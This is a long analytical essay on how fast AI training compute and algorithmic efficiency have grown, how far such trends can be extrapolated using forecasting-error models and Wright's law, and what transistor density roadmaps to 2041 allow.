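The cost of training a leading model has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, or 0.54 orders of magnitude. The computing used for training has grown by 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, so computing per dollar should have grown by the difference, 0.16, which is close to the measured 0.17. By this estimate, higher spending produced a little over three quarters of the growth in computing.

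The close match is partly luck. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold for yearly growth in training compute, which alone would allow a remainder from 0.06 to 0.23. The price-performance figure also starts in 2023, not 2020.

The growth can also be split by hardware use instead of spending. A developer can do more computing in one training run by using more chips, running them for longer or buying faster ones. Epoch AI measured all three for leading models since 2018.

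| Source of growth | Growth per year | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|
| More chips in each run | 1.69× | 0.23 |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 0.18 |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 0.15 |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 0.62 |

The three parts add up to only 0.56 because some models lack data on at least one part. "Faster chips" means speed per chip regardless of price, so it differs from price-performance, although the two rates happen to be close.

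Longer runs will probably be the first of the three to stop helping. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a developer who starts a run too early spends months using outdated technology. Suppose these improvements make a month of computing more productive at a continuous rate of g per year, and that a run keeps the technology it started with. The useful work done by a run of T years that must finish by a fixed date is then proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is highest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, which makes g about 1.4 and the best length 8.6 months. Since 2020 the length of runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year. At that pace the longest runs would reach 8.6 months around May 2027, with an uncertainty interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

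### How long the next factors of ten would take

The time it takes to gain a given number of orders of magnitude of computing is that number divided by the number gained per year, so it depends heavily on how spending changes.

| If training compute grows | OOM per year | Four more OOM | Twelve more OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| as it has since 2020 | 0.70 | 5.7 years | 17 years |
| the same way, but with no further lengthening of runs | 0.55 | 7.2 years | 22 years |
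| only as fast as total chip sales | 0.40 | 10 years | 30 years |
| only through better price-performance, with flat spending | 0.17 | about 24 years | about 70 years |

The 17 years in the first row is not a realistic forecast, because it requires spending per run to rise by more than nine orders of magnitude, or about two billion times. OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, and two billion times that is about ten thousand times the world's yearly economic output. Anyone who expects twelve more orders of magnitude of computing within a few decades has to explain where they would come from once spending levels off.

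Even four more orders of magnitude are hard to get at the current rate, because the supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest runs. Epoch AI found that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If a training run needs five times as much chip capacity each year while sales grow 2.5-fold, its share of new chips doubles every year. Starting from 1 percent, it would need all of them in less than seven years. The share grows more slowly while runs are still getting longer, because the same chips then do more work in each run. If runs become 1.4 times as long each year, the share rises by about 43 percent a year instead of doubling.

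A company can put off the problem by taking computing from other users or from its own experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If they started with 20 percent and their computing quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, their share would reach about 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. They could then grow only as fast as total supply. As of November 2026, Anthropic's spending on computing was still growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

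Companies could also shift more of their existing computing budgets to final training runs. The $500 million for final runs was only about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. Moving the entire research budget into one run would therefore gain one order of magnitude, but only once, and it would leave nothing for the experiments developers use to decide what to train.

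### A rate that could not last

Training compute once seemed to be growing even faster. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That is 1.06 orders of magnitude a year, or a tenfold gain in a little over eleven months. Compute had grown more than 300,000-fold, while doubling every two years would have given a factor of 7. From 1959 to 2012, training compute had doubled about every two years.

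Most of the new growth came from using more chips at once. Researchers typically trained on one to eight GPUs between 2012 and 2014 and on 10 to 100 over the next two years, then found ways to divide the work further. OpenAI said cost would eventually limit this but thought the trend could last several more years. It reasoned that the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware, so "absolute limits remain far away".

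With chips improving by less than 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, spending on one run would have had to grow by about 0.9 orders of magnitude a year for the trend to continue. At that rate, it would rise from $5 million to $1 trillion, or 5.3 orders of magnitude, in about six years. Within two months of the post, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that such growth would soon become unaffordable. Many readers took the trend as a sign that very capable AI would arrive sooner. Garfinkel replied in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that the data could equally support the opposite view. If progress had depended on a rise in computing that couldn't continue, it might slow when the rise did.

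Training compute has since grown much more slowly than the extrapolation would have predicted. The series ran from AlexNet, an image classifier that took about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP to train, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that took about 1.4 × 10^23. Doubling every 3.4 months from AlphaGo Zero's publication in October 2017 gives about 2 × 10^31 FLOP by July 2025. That is nearly 50,000 times the roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4, which xAI released that month and which still has the largest training run known to Epoch AI.

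Part of the error was in the measured trend. AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master used most of their training compute to generate data by simulating games. Epoch AI found that including these two programs makes growth look faster before their release and slower after it. It also suspects that growth really did slow once training runs passed about 10^22 FLOP and required large dedicated clusters, but it isn't confident in that explanation. Epoch AI estimates that growth has averaged 4.4-fold a year since 2010.

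The fivefold trend may be weakening too. Epoch AI explained in September 2025 that OpenAI used less computing for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. No known run is that large. But developers have published little about their training compute since early 2025, so this is weak evidence of a slowdown.

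### Effective compute and the count of orders of magnitude

Counting operations misses improvements in how developers use them. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the computing, a developer who uses as much computing as before gets a model that would previously have needed twice as much. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the gain in efficiency over a fixed earlier method, so the two add when expressed in orders of magnitude. People usually call the efficiency gain algorithmic progress, although it includes better training data as well as better algorithms.

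Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, made this sum famous as "counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude). A former OpenAI researcher, he argued that AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that believing this required only "believing in straight lines on a graph". *Situational Awareness Summarized* recounts his estimate that training compute rose 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, and would rise another 2 to 3 by 2027. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach) gives his yearly rates as half an order of magnitude from computing and another half from algorithms, so effective compute would grow about tenfold a year. He then added "unhobbling", his term for changes such as letting a model reason step by step or use tools.

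His estimate of half an order of magnitude for computing was, if anything, low compared with the 0.70 measured since 2020. His estimate of another half for algorithms is much harder to check. One approach is to pick a capability level and see how the computing needed to reach it falls over time, but this often leaves only a few models to compare. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the computing. Over a year, that rate would reduce the computing needed by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million.

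Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried a statistical approach. They combined scores from 38 standard tests to put 179 models on a single capability scale, then assumed that

C = k × ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b is the quality of its methods. Computing and methods have improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate. To isolate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, within each of three generations of its LLaMA models. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is worth as much as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The three generations gave separate estimates of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range ran from no gain to 50-fold.

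*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had earlier found that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 8.4 months for pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reached each capability level with the least computing. At the low end, Gundlach estimates 1.6-fold progress a year in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, with data and model size held fixed.

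Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running a model rather than training one. Between April 2024 and late 2025, the price of reaching a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year. To isolate the contribution of algorithms, they then used only models that anyone can download and run, where competition should keep margins low, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this figure and the similar 2024 estimate for training measure different things. A developer can spend more on training to get a small model that is cheap to run, which lowers the price without making training more efficient.

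| Estimate | Gain per year | OOM per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 0.20 | training, with data and size fixed |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7× | 0.43 | pre-training |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 0.48 | running a model |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 0.77 | mostly pre-training |
| Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* | 10× | 1.00 | all training, a best guess |
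| MIRI | 60× | 1.76 | catching up with earlier models |

The tenfold figure is Anson Ho's personal guess from February 2026, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

These gains can reasonably be added to the growth in training compute, because a method that halves the computing needed at every scale is as useful as twice the computing. Comparisons at equal training compute also show large improvements. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, did much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, a difference Epoch AI translates into a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

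Better algorithms shorten these waits by adding 0.43 to 1.0 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year. At the present growth of training compute, gaining four orders of magnitude of effective compute would take 2.4 to 3.5 years. With flat spending, it would take 3.4 to 6.7 years instead of 24, if algorithms keep improving at the same rate even when computing grows more slowly.

### When better algorithms need more computing

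That condition may not hold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested it by training small models with old and new methods. It compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

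The Transformer's error falls faster than the old method's as training compute increases. Suppose the part of the error that training can remove shrinks as C^(−α) with the old method and as C^(−β) with the new one, where C is training compute and β is larger than α. Setting the errors equal shows that the old method needs compute proportional to C^(β/α) to match the new one at C. The efficiency gain is therefore proportional to C^(β/α − 1), which increases with C, so a single invention looks like new algorithmic progress every year as long as training compute keeps growing.

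Gundlach and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that the total gain since 2012 was 3,360-fold, or 3.5 orders of magnitude, at about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, where the trend among notable models stood in 2023. Two changes that help more at larger scale, the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, account for about 88 percent of those orders of magnitude. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain was only about 20-fold. Even for improvements that worked equally well at every scale, multiplying their separate effects overstated the combined gain. On a small model, those effects, including the change of design, implied a 21.7-fold gain, but the improvements together gave 7.9-fold.

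The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the design used for comparison. The efficiency of a series of ever larger modern Transformers grows 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but doesn't grow at all relative to an ordinary Transformer, because the modern design is twice as efficient at every size. The 63 percent assumes that training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, so each order of magnitude of compute brings about 0.35 orders of magnitude more from algorithms. If all algorithmic progress worked this way, flat spending would slow it to 0.06 orders of magnitude a year, and four orders of magnitude of effective compute would take about 17 years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers a more extreme case, in which better algorithms add nothing until developers have enough training compute to exploit them.

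The experiments are too small to settle the matter. The Transformers had at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and the results for 2023 depend on extending fitted lines across several orders of magnitude. The team also left out the later stages of training and did no experiments on data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found that better data contributed more to pre-training efficiency between 2019 and 2025 than better model designs did. Ho notes that models improved over the year before his February 2026 essay without much growth in training compute, which suggests that the gains came more from data than from methods that need scale.

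Some gains from data, however, depend on computing already used to train another model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute, but only because someone had already trained the teacher. Distillation appears as a large gain in efficiency in estimates that leave out the teacher's computing, although it does little to help a developer train a model that outperforms all existing ones.

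Adding up these gains can also count some of them twice, because newer estimates of algorithmic progress include some improvements from the later stages of training, which Aschenbrenner lists separately as unhobbling. For example, the first reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics tests about as much as ten times more training compute would have, and that tenfold gain should be counted only once.

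The dispute matters most for forecasts in which algorithms improve enormously while computing barely grows. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median estimate of a gain of about six orders of magnitude in effective compute in the first year after AI fully takes over AI research at a company. Ho gives about a 15 percent chance of five orders of magnitude of progress from software alone in one year, partly because he expects a shortage of computing to hold it back.

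## How the error grows when the trend is carried forward

The argument's second premise is that computing will keep growing. Nobody can be sure of that, but we can check how far similar forecasts have missed before. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for the error of a simple cost forecast and tested it on thousands of past forecasts for 53 technologies. For the cost of a transistor, the formula gives a typical error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude after twenty years, on an expected fall of 4.3. A forecast with that error would still be quite useful, but this one has probably missed actual transistor costs by about two orders of magnitude.

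### Whether a bad year is ever made up

The usual way to extend Moore's law is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of cost:

y_t = y₀ + μt + e_t,

where y_t is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the yearly trend and e_t is that year's deviation from the line. The deviations are independent of each other, so a bad year has no effect on later ones. If a shortage makes chips 30 percent dearer than the line this year, the forecast for next year is still on the line.

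Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift instead:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t.

Each year the logarithm of cost changes by an average amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n_t. The next year's change starts from the new level, so the cost has no tendency to return to the earlier trend line. After τ years, the logarithm has changed by μτ plus the sum of τ shocks. Positive and negative shocks partly cancel, but their sum still tends to move further from zero over time.

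A random walk forecast also starts from the latest cost, while a fitted line may start above or below it. When Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) extended a fitted line for the cost of solar electricity in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, their forecast dropped sharply in its first year because recent costs had been above the line.

Most of the available series have only 15 or 20 yearly figures, too few for a statistical test to show which model is right. Farmer and Lafond chose the random walk because it forecast better on average, especially a few years ahead. Moore's law does not appear to be an exception. Chipmakers worked to a common roadmap, and a firm that missed a date had every reason to catch up, but the transistor data show no sign that the effects of bad years were partly temporary. If anything, a bad year was slightly more likely to come after another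 bad year.

### The error formula

To forecast τ years ahead with a random walk, one estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes and adds it to the latest value τ times. The intermediate values cancel out of that average, so it depends only on the first and last costs in the period, and an unusual cost at either end changes the slope of the whole forecast.

Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. The first is that new shocks will arrive. Each has variance K², so τ of them add up to a variance of τK². The second is that the estimated drift is itself a bit off. An average of m changes has variance K²/m, and the forecast repeats the same mistake τ times, which multiplies the variance by τ². Together these give

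expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m).

For forecasts much shorter than the record behind them, the first term dominates and the typical error grows with the square root of τ, so looking four times as far ahead doubles the error. The two terms are equal when τ equals m. Beyond that, most of the error comes from having the wrong slope, and the error grows almost in proportion to τ.

The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same m changes, which multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This raises the error by about 6 percent with 37 changes and doubles it with five. With three or fewer, the expected squared error is not finite. The estimate that computing per dollar on AI chips grows 49 percent a year covers only three years, which is too few yearly changes for the formula.

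Real shocks also persist. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by letting a fraction θ of each shock carry over into the next year's change. The expected squared error becomes

K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)].

A value of θ = 0.63 matched the errors of past forecasts. With that value and a long record, the typical error at long range is nearly 40 percent larger than the simple formula gives.

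### Twenty years of transistor costs

Farmer and Lafond's transistor series covers 38 years, which gives 37 yearly changes. The drift is −0.50 and the noise K is 0.24, both in natural logarithms. Costs therefore fell by about 39 percent in an average year, or tenfold every 4.6 years. Dividing by 2.303 converts natural logarithms to orders of magnitude, so the median forecast is that costs will fall by 0.50 × 20 / 2.303, or 4.3 orders of magnitude, over twenty years.

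With 37 changes, τ + τ²/m is 20 + 400/37, or 30.8. Multiplying its square root, 5.55, by 0.24 and converting to orders of magnitude gives a standard error of 0.58. With only the last five changes, τ + τ²/m is 100 and the standard error is 1.04. Allowing for persistent shocks raises the standard errors to 0.79 and 1.36. The table repeats the calculation for other horizons, treating K as known.

| Years ahead | Median fall (OOM) | Standard error, 37 changes, independent shocks | Standard error, 37 changes, persistent shocks | Standard error, 5 changes, persistent shocks |
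|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 4.3 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 1.36 |
| 30 | 6.5 | 0.77 | 1.05 | 1.98 |

Using the full record and assuming that shocks persist, the 95 percent range for the fall in transistor cost after twenty years is 2.8 to 5.9 orders of magnitude, or about 600 to 800,000 times cheaper. In terms of timing, though, one standard error means reaching a given cost only about three and a half years early or late. Fitting a line and treating the yearly scatter as temporary noise around it would give a standard error of only about 0.1 orders of magnitude, which can make a forecaster far too confident.

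A fall of twelve orders of magnitude would take 55 years at the same drift, with a standard error of 1.7. The formula can be applied that far ahead, but the evidence for it is much weaker over so long a period.

Even the twenty-year result depends on debatable inputs. The value of 0.63 for θ comes from all the technologies together, while the transistor series alone gives 0.19, which would lower the standard error from 0.79 to 0.67. Estimates of θ from single series are unreliable, so the pooled value is probably better. The noise estimate could also be too low. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies tend to be less predictable, and their fitted line implies a K of about 0.40 for one improving as fast as transistors did. DRAM, the main type of computer memory chip, improved a little more slowly and had a K of 0.38. If the transistor record was smooth partly by luck, the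 standard error after twenty years would be about 1.3 orders of magnitude.

### Thousands of forecasts, many of them about milk

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting. They took six years of a technology's costs, forecast the cost in every later year on record, compared the forecasts with the actual costs, then moved the six-year window forward a year and repeated the process. This gave 8,212 possible forecasts, of which 6,391 were for no more than twenty years ahead. Because the windows overlap, the errors are not independent, so they also simulated many datasets of the same size to see how much the results should vary by chance.

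The errors grew with time much as the formula implies. When the formula left out persistent shocks, it predicted squared errors about half as large as the actual ones. Using longer records reduced the error by roughly the expected amount, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest record tested in detail. If the drifts had changed often, old data would have made the forecasts worse.

There is less evidence about long horizons than the number of forecasts suggests. Judging from the lengths of the series, only nine of the 53 technologies have enough data for a twenty-year hindcast, and only two of the nine, transistors and DRAM, are computer hardware. Of the 121 hindcasts at that distance, 54 come from a 79-year series on American milk. Farmer and Lafond found the same overall pattern when they gave each technology equal weight and when they extended the test to 73 years. But the next longest series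 have 40 years of data, so every hindcast more than 34 years ahead comes from the milk series.

The choice of technologies may also have made the errors look smaller. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity. They based this decision on each technology's whole record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. A technology whose costs fell for ten years and then rose might fail the test, which would remove one of the cases where extrapolation worked worst. The results held when they removed half the technologies at random, but that check can't detect bias in how the sample was chosen.

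That bias probably begins earlier, when someone decides to publish a cost series. Most of the data come from studies of technologies that were getting cheaper, and 39 of the 53 series are for chemicals and metals. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues later used much the same data in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) and warned that the sample probably has a strong bias.

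It is less clear whether long forecasts tend to be too optimistic. In the hindcasts, progress more than 11 years ahead was usually a little slower than forecast, although there were few data at that range. But *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a comparison in which the costs of six energy technologies fell faster than every method had predicted. It also reports that Zhang and colleagues fitted the Moore's law trend to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014, and that all the counts from 2014 to 2018 fell within their prediction intervals. Four years is a short test, though, especially for a forecast based on 44 years of data.

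### When the trend itself changes

Farmer and Lafond's model assumes a constant drift. Real trends sometimes break, but they argue that breaks are not common or large enough to make forecasting useless, and the hindcast errors already include the effects of breaks in their sample. This is reassuring about technologies on average, but doesn't help much with a particular technology that may be close to a break.

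The growth rate of transistor density has changed sharply at least once. In *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) studied chips from Fairchild and Intel between 1959 and 2013, using density to separate the effect of smaller transistors from that of larger chips. Density doubled every 17 months until about 1973 and every 33 months after that. A forecaster who extended the first rate from 1973 to 1993 would have expected growth of 4.2 orders of magnitude, but the second rate gives 2.2. If density was as noisy as transistor cost, this error of two orders of magnitude is about twice the standard error that the formula gives for a 13-year record.

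Burg and Ausubel suggest that growth was more uneven than even these two rates show. They describe six waves, each with density growing at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changing for at least three. If so, a forecast based on five years of data depends mostly on where in a wave it starts, and the waves would be one source of persistent shocks. The statistical support for six waves is modest, because fitting six curves to about fifty years of data makes it easy to mistake noise for a pattern.

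The transistor cost forecast can now be roughly checked too. Farmer and Lafond don't say when the series ends, but one of their sources is a 2006 piece by Moore, so it probably stops around 2005. In that case, their median forecast was that cost would fall by 4.3 orders of magnitude by about 2025. Even if density had kept doubling every two years, cost per transistor would have fallen by only about 2.1 orders of magnitude, given how the cost of processing silicon has risen since the early 2000s.

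*Measuring Moore's Law* (2021), by the economist Kenneth Flamm, puts the historical fall in manufacturing cost per transistor at 20 to 30 percent a year, which would mean a total fall of 1.9 to 3.1 orders of magnitude over the same period. That pace may not have lasted. Flamm described Moore's law in 2017 slides as slowing and close to its end, and according to 3DTested's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, cost per transistor stopped falling a decade ago.

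At 2.1 orders of magnitude, the outcome would be nearly three standard errors short of the median forecast. Under the model, a shortfall this large should happen less than once in a hundred tries. Differences in the data may explain some of the gap, because Farmer and Lafond mix costs with selling prices and Flamm measures manufacturing cost, but only a large discrepancy would explain all of it. An engineer in 2005 would also have known that voltages had almost stopped falling and that each generation of silicon was getting more expensive to process. The formula uses only past costs, so its forecast doesn't reflect such warnings.

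### Does cost fall with time or with production?

Extending a trend by date also assumes that the passage of time is what matters. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an aeroplane falls with the number built so far. Under what people now call Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production reduces the cost of a unit by the same percentage:

cost = a × Z^ω,

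where Z is cumulative production, ω is a negative exponent and a is a constant. One possible reason is that workers and managers learn from experience, but cumulative production could also be standing in for research spending or other kinds of effort.

Nagy and colleagues compared Wright's law with five alternatives, using data on 62 technologies. One alternative was the general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time. Another, based on economies of scale, made cost depend on annual production. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. A more flexible model that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers left it out of the final comparison. The choice of technology affected the size of the error about ten times as much as the choice of law.

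The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially as well. If cumulative production grows at a rate r, Wright's law implies that cost changes by ωr a year, a constant drift, as in Moore's law. Cumulative production is also smoother than annual production, because one unusual year makes little difference to a total built up over many years. The data therefore contain hardly any variation that could separate the effect of production from the effect of time.

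Lafond and colleagues estimate, for example, that transistor production grew 80 percent a year, or 0.585 in natural logarithms. The exponent ω is −0.849, so each doubling of cumulative production cut the cost by about 44 percent. Multiplying −0.849 by the growth of cumulative production, 0.582, gives a drift in log cost of −0.494 a year, compared with −0.498 measured directly from costs.

The laws give different forecasts as soon as production growth changes. When production grows 80 percent a year, all the transistors made in earlier years total about 1.26 times the current year's output. If output then stayed flat for twenty years, cumulative production would grow about 17-fold, and under Wright's law the cost would fall by 1.0 orders of magnitude instead of 4.3.

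| Transistor output over the next 20 years | Fall under Moore's law (OOM) | Fall under Wright's law (OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| grows 80 percent a year | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| grows 20 percent a year | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| stays flat | 4.3 | 1.0 |

A forecaster who uses Wright's law therefore has to forecast sales first. But sales also depend on cost, since people buy more transistors when they are cheaper. So a strong correlation between production and cost doesn't show how much of the fall in cost production caused.

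Separating the effect of production experience from that of time requires a period when output changed for reasons unrelated to cost. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) used American military production in the Second World War, when battlefield needs largely determined demand. Output rose steeply and later fell, so it was less closely correlated with time than usual. Ford's production of one armoured car reached 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of labour per car kept falling. Across several datasets, including more than 500 products, Lafond and colleagues attributed about half of the fall in costs to production experience and half to a trend over time, though the split varied a lot between products.

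Nobody knows whether the same split applies to transistors, and the historical cost data provide little evidence either way. If it did apply, flat output for twenty years would reduce the expected fall from 4.3 to about 2.7 orders of magnitude, a change of more than two of the formula's standard errors.

### More and more researchers for the same growth

Research effort had to keep growing as well as sales. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated how much research it took to keep transistor counts doubling every two years. They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the average wage of highly educated workers to get an effective number of researchers. Between 1971 and 2014, this number rose 18-fold while the growth rate of transistor counts stayed about the same. Growth per researcher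 therefore fell by an average of 6.8 percent a year, halving about every ten years.

The 18-fold figure depends on what counts as relevant research. It falls to 8 if only the share of each firm's research that its patents suggest was on semiconductors is counted. It rises to 352 if only Intel and its competitor AMD are counted, but that mostly reflects the growth of two companies that started small. In 1971, Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the spending in the main estimate. Leaving out the early research of firms that later disappeared would exaggerate the increase, so Bloom and colleagues tried to include those firms. Even the lowest estimate is a large rise. The calculation also assumes that Moore's law didn't slow down, and any slowdown would make the fall in research productivity larger.

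If research productivity keeps falling at 6.8 percent a year, another twenty years of doubling every two years would need nearly four times as many researchers as at the start. With a fixed number of researchers, progress would slow. Suppose that research gets harder because chips become more advanced, and not simply because time passes. The 6.8 percent annual fall, set against the 35 percent annual growth in Moore's law, then implies that research productivity is proportional to the transistor count to the power −0.19. Twenty years of constant effort would then raise the count by 1.9 orders of magnitude instead of 3.0. Steady growth in transistor counts therefore requires steeply rising research spending, and whether it continues depends partly on whether chipmakers can still afford the increase.

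### A forecast from 2021, reviewed four years later

In late 2021, one essayist disputed the popular view that chips had nearly stopped improving. The essayist argued that the trend in transistor density had been surprisingly robust, that the physical limits people cited left more room than they seemed to, and that companies could in any case buy far more chips. Replying to a critic, the essayist expected progress to match the industry's roadmap roughly until 2028. The roadmap made an easily checked forecast that the half-pitch, half the distance between repeated features on a chip, would reach 8 nanometres in 2028.

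The author's own review four years later was mixed. The roadmap had moved the 8-nanometre date to 2033, but partly because manufacturers had found other ways to fit more onto a chip. The densest chips on sale were only about 35 percent denser than the best of 2021. That is a gain of 0.13 orders of magnitude, compared with the 0.6 that doubling every two years would have given. A new generation was about to arrive, and the author noted that density had often been below the trend just before a new generation. But that generation was expected to make SRAM, the fast memory built into processors, less than 20 percent denser, and the author regretted not having seen how serious this problem would become.

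The forecast did better on spending, which grew enormously. AI chips also improved so quickly, largely through specialised circuits, that it was hard to tell how much transistor density had contributed. DRAM density was growing only about twofold per decade, but that was still faster than the author had expected. The essay would count as a successful forecast of AI hardware, but probably not of Moore's law.

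The critic's forecast is easier to score because he gave probabilities. He put a 65 percent chance on standard AI chips performing about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10 percent chance on about a hundred times as many. By the time of the review, a rough estimate put the gain at 2.9-fold, on course for about eightfold by 2028. Even this forecast is hard to judge exactly, because chip designers moved much of their hardware to shorter number formats over the same years.

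## How many more factors of ten chips, power and money allow

A forecast based only on past costs doesn't account for how much room is left for improvement. In computing, that depends on how small transistors can get, how much energy each operation needs, how much electricity is available and how much people will spend. A single training run using the present kind of chip and a tenth of the world's electricity could be about six orders of magnitude larger than the largest known one. A run twelve orders of magnitude larger would require a different way of computing, a much larger economy, or both.

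### Transistor density up to 2041

Density growth has already slowed to only about 35 percent between 2021 and late 2025. Chipmakers now bring out a new node, or generation of manufacturing technology, about every three years, with smaller improvements in between.

SRAM, a processor's built-in memory, has shrunk less than logic. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, barely changed the size of its SRAM cell between its 5 nm and 2 nm nodes. It plans to shrink the cell again at its A14 node, due around 2028. If logic shrinks and memory doesn't, designers have to give memory a growing share of the chip or make do with less memory.

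The most detailed public plan for further shrinking comes from imec, a Belgian research centre that works with TSMC, Intel, Samsung and others. Node names such as N2 and A14 no longer measure anything on the chip, but imec's 2026 roadmap also gives two physical dimensions: the gate pitch, which is the distance between the centres of neighbouring transistor gates, and the cell height, which is the height of the standard blocks from which designers build logic. Engineers multiply the two to get an area that serves as a rough guide to density. The table lists this area, calculated from the dimensions in Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*.

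| Node | Expected | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Area (nm²) | Density (N2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | now | 48 | 132 | 6,336 | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5,175 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 4,116 | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 3,360 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2,688 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 1,950 | 3.2 |

If everything goes to plan, density will therefore rise by half an order of magnitude in twelve years, doubling about every seven years. Moore's two-year doubling would multiply it by 64 over the same twelve years. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) describes one further node, A2, in about 2041. If A2 raises density as much as A3, the total increase will be about 4.5-fold, or 0.65 orders of magnitude.

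The later gains depend on a new structure called the complementary field-effect transistor (CFET). Logic circuits use transistors in pairs, an n-type and a p-type, with one switched on when the other is off. At present the two sit side by side with a gap between them. A CFET stacks one on top of the other, so the gap no longer adds to the height of the cell. imec expects CFETs to enter production at A7, with both transistors formed on one wafer in a single sequence of steps. Later versions would join separately made layers, and eventually replace the silicon that carries the current with sheets a few atoms thick. The shorter cells in the table already include the benefit of stacking, so doubling the density again for CFETs would count that benefit twice.

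Denser transistors will not necessarily be faster. A smaller cell has narrower channels, which carry less current, and more stray capacitance. imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* describes simulations of a ring oscillator, a loop of 15 simple switching circuits that engineers use to test speed. At A7, reducing the capacitance was enough to match the speed of N2. A5 also needed a differently shaped transistor, and A3 needed silicon crystals with different orientations for the n-type and p-type parts. All these changes kept the speed about constant while limiting the rise in heat. imec has made working test devices with some of the new features, but mass production is years away and roadmap dates slip. The 8-nanometre half-pitch, for example, was delayed by five years.

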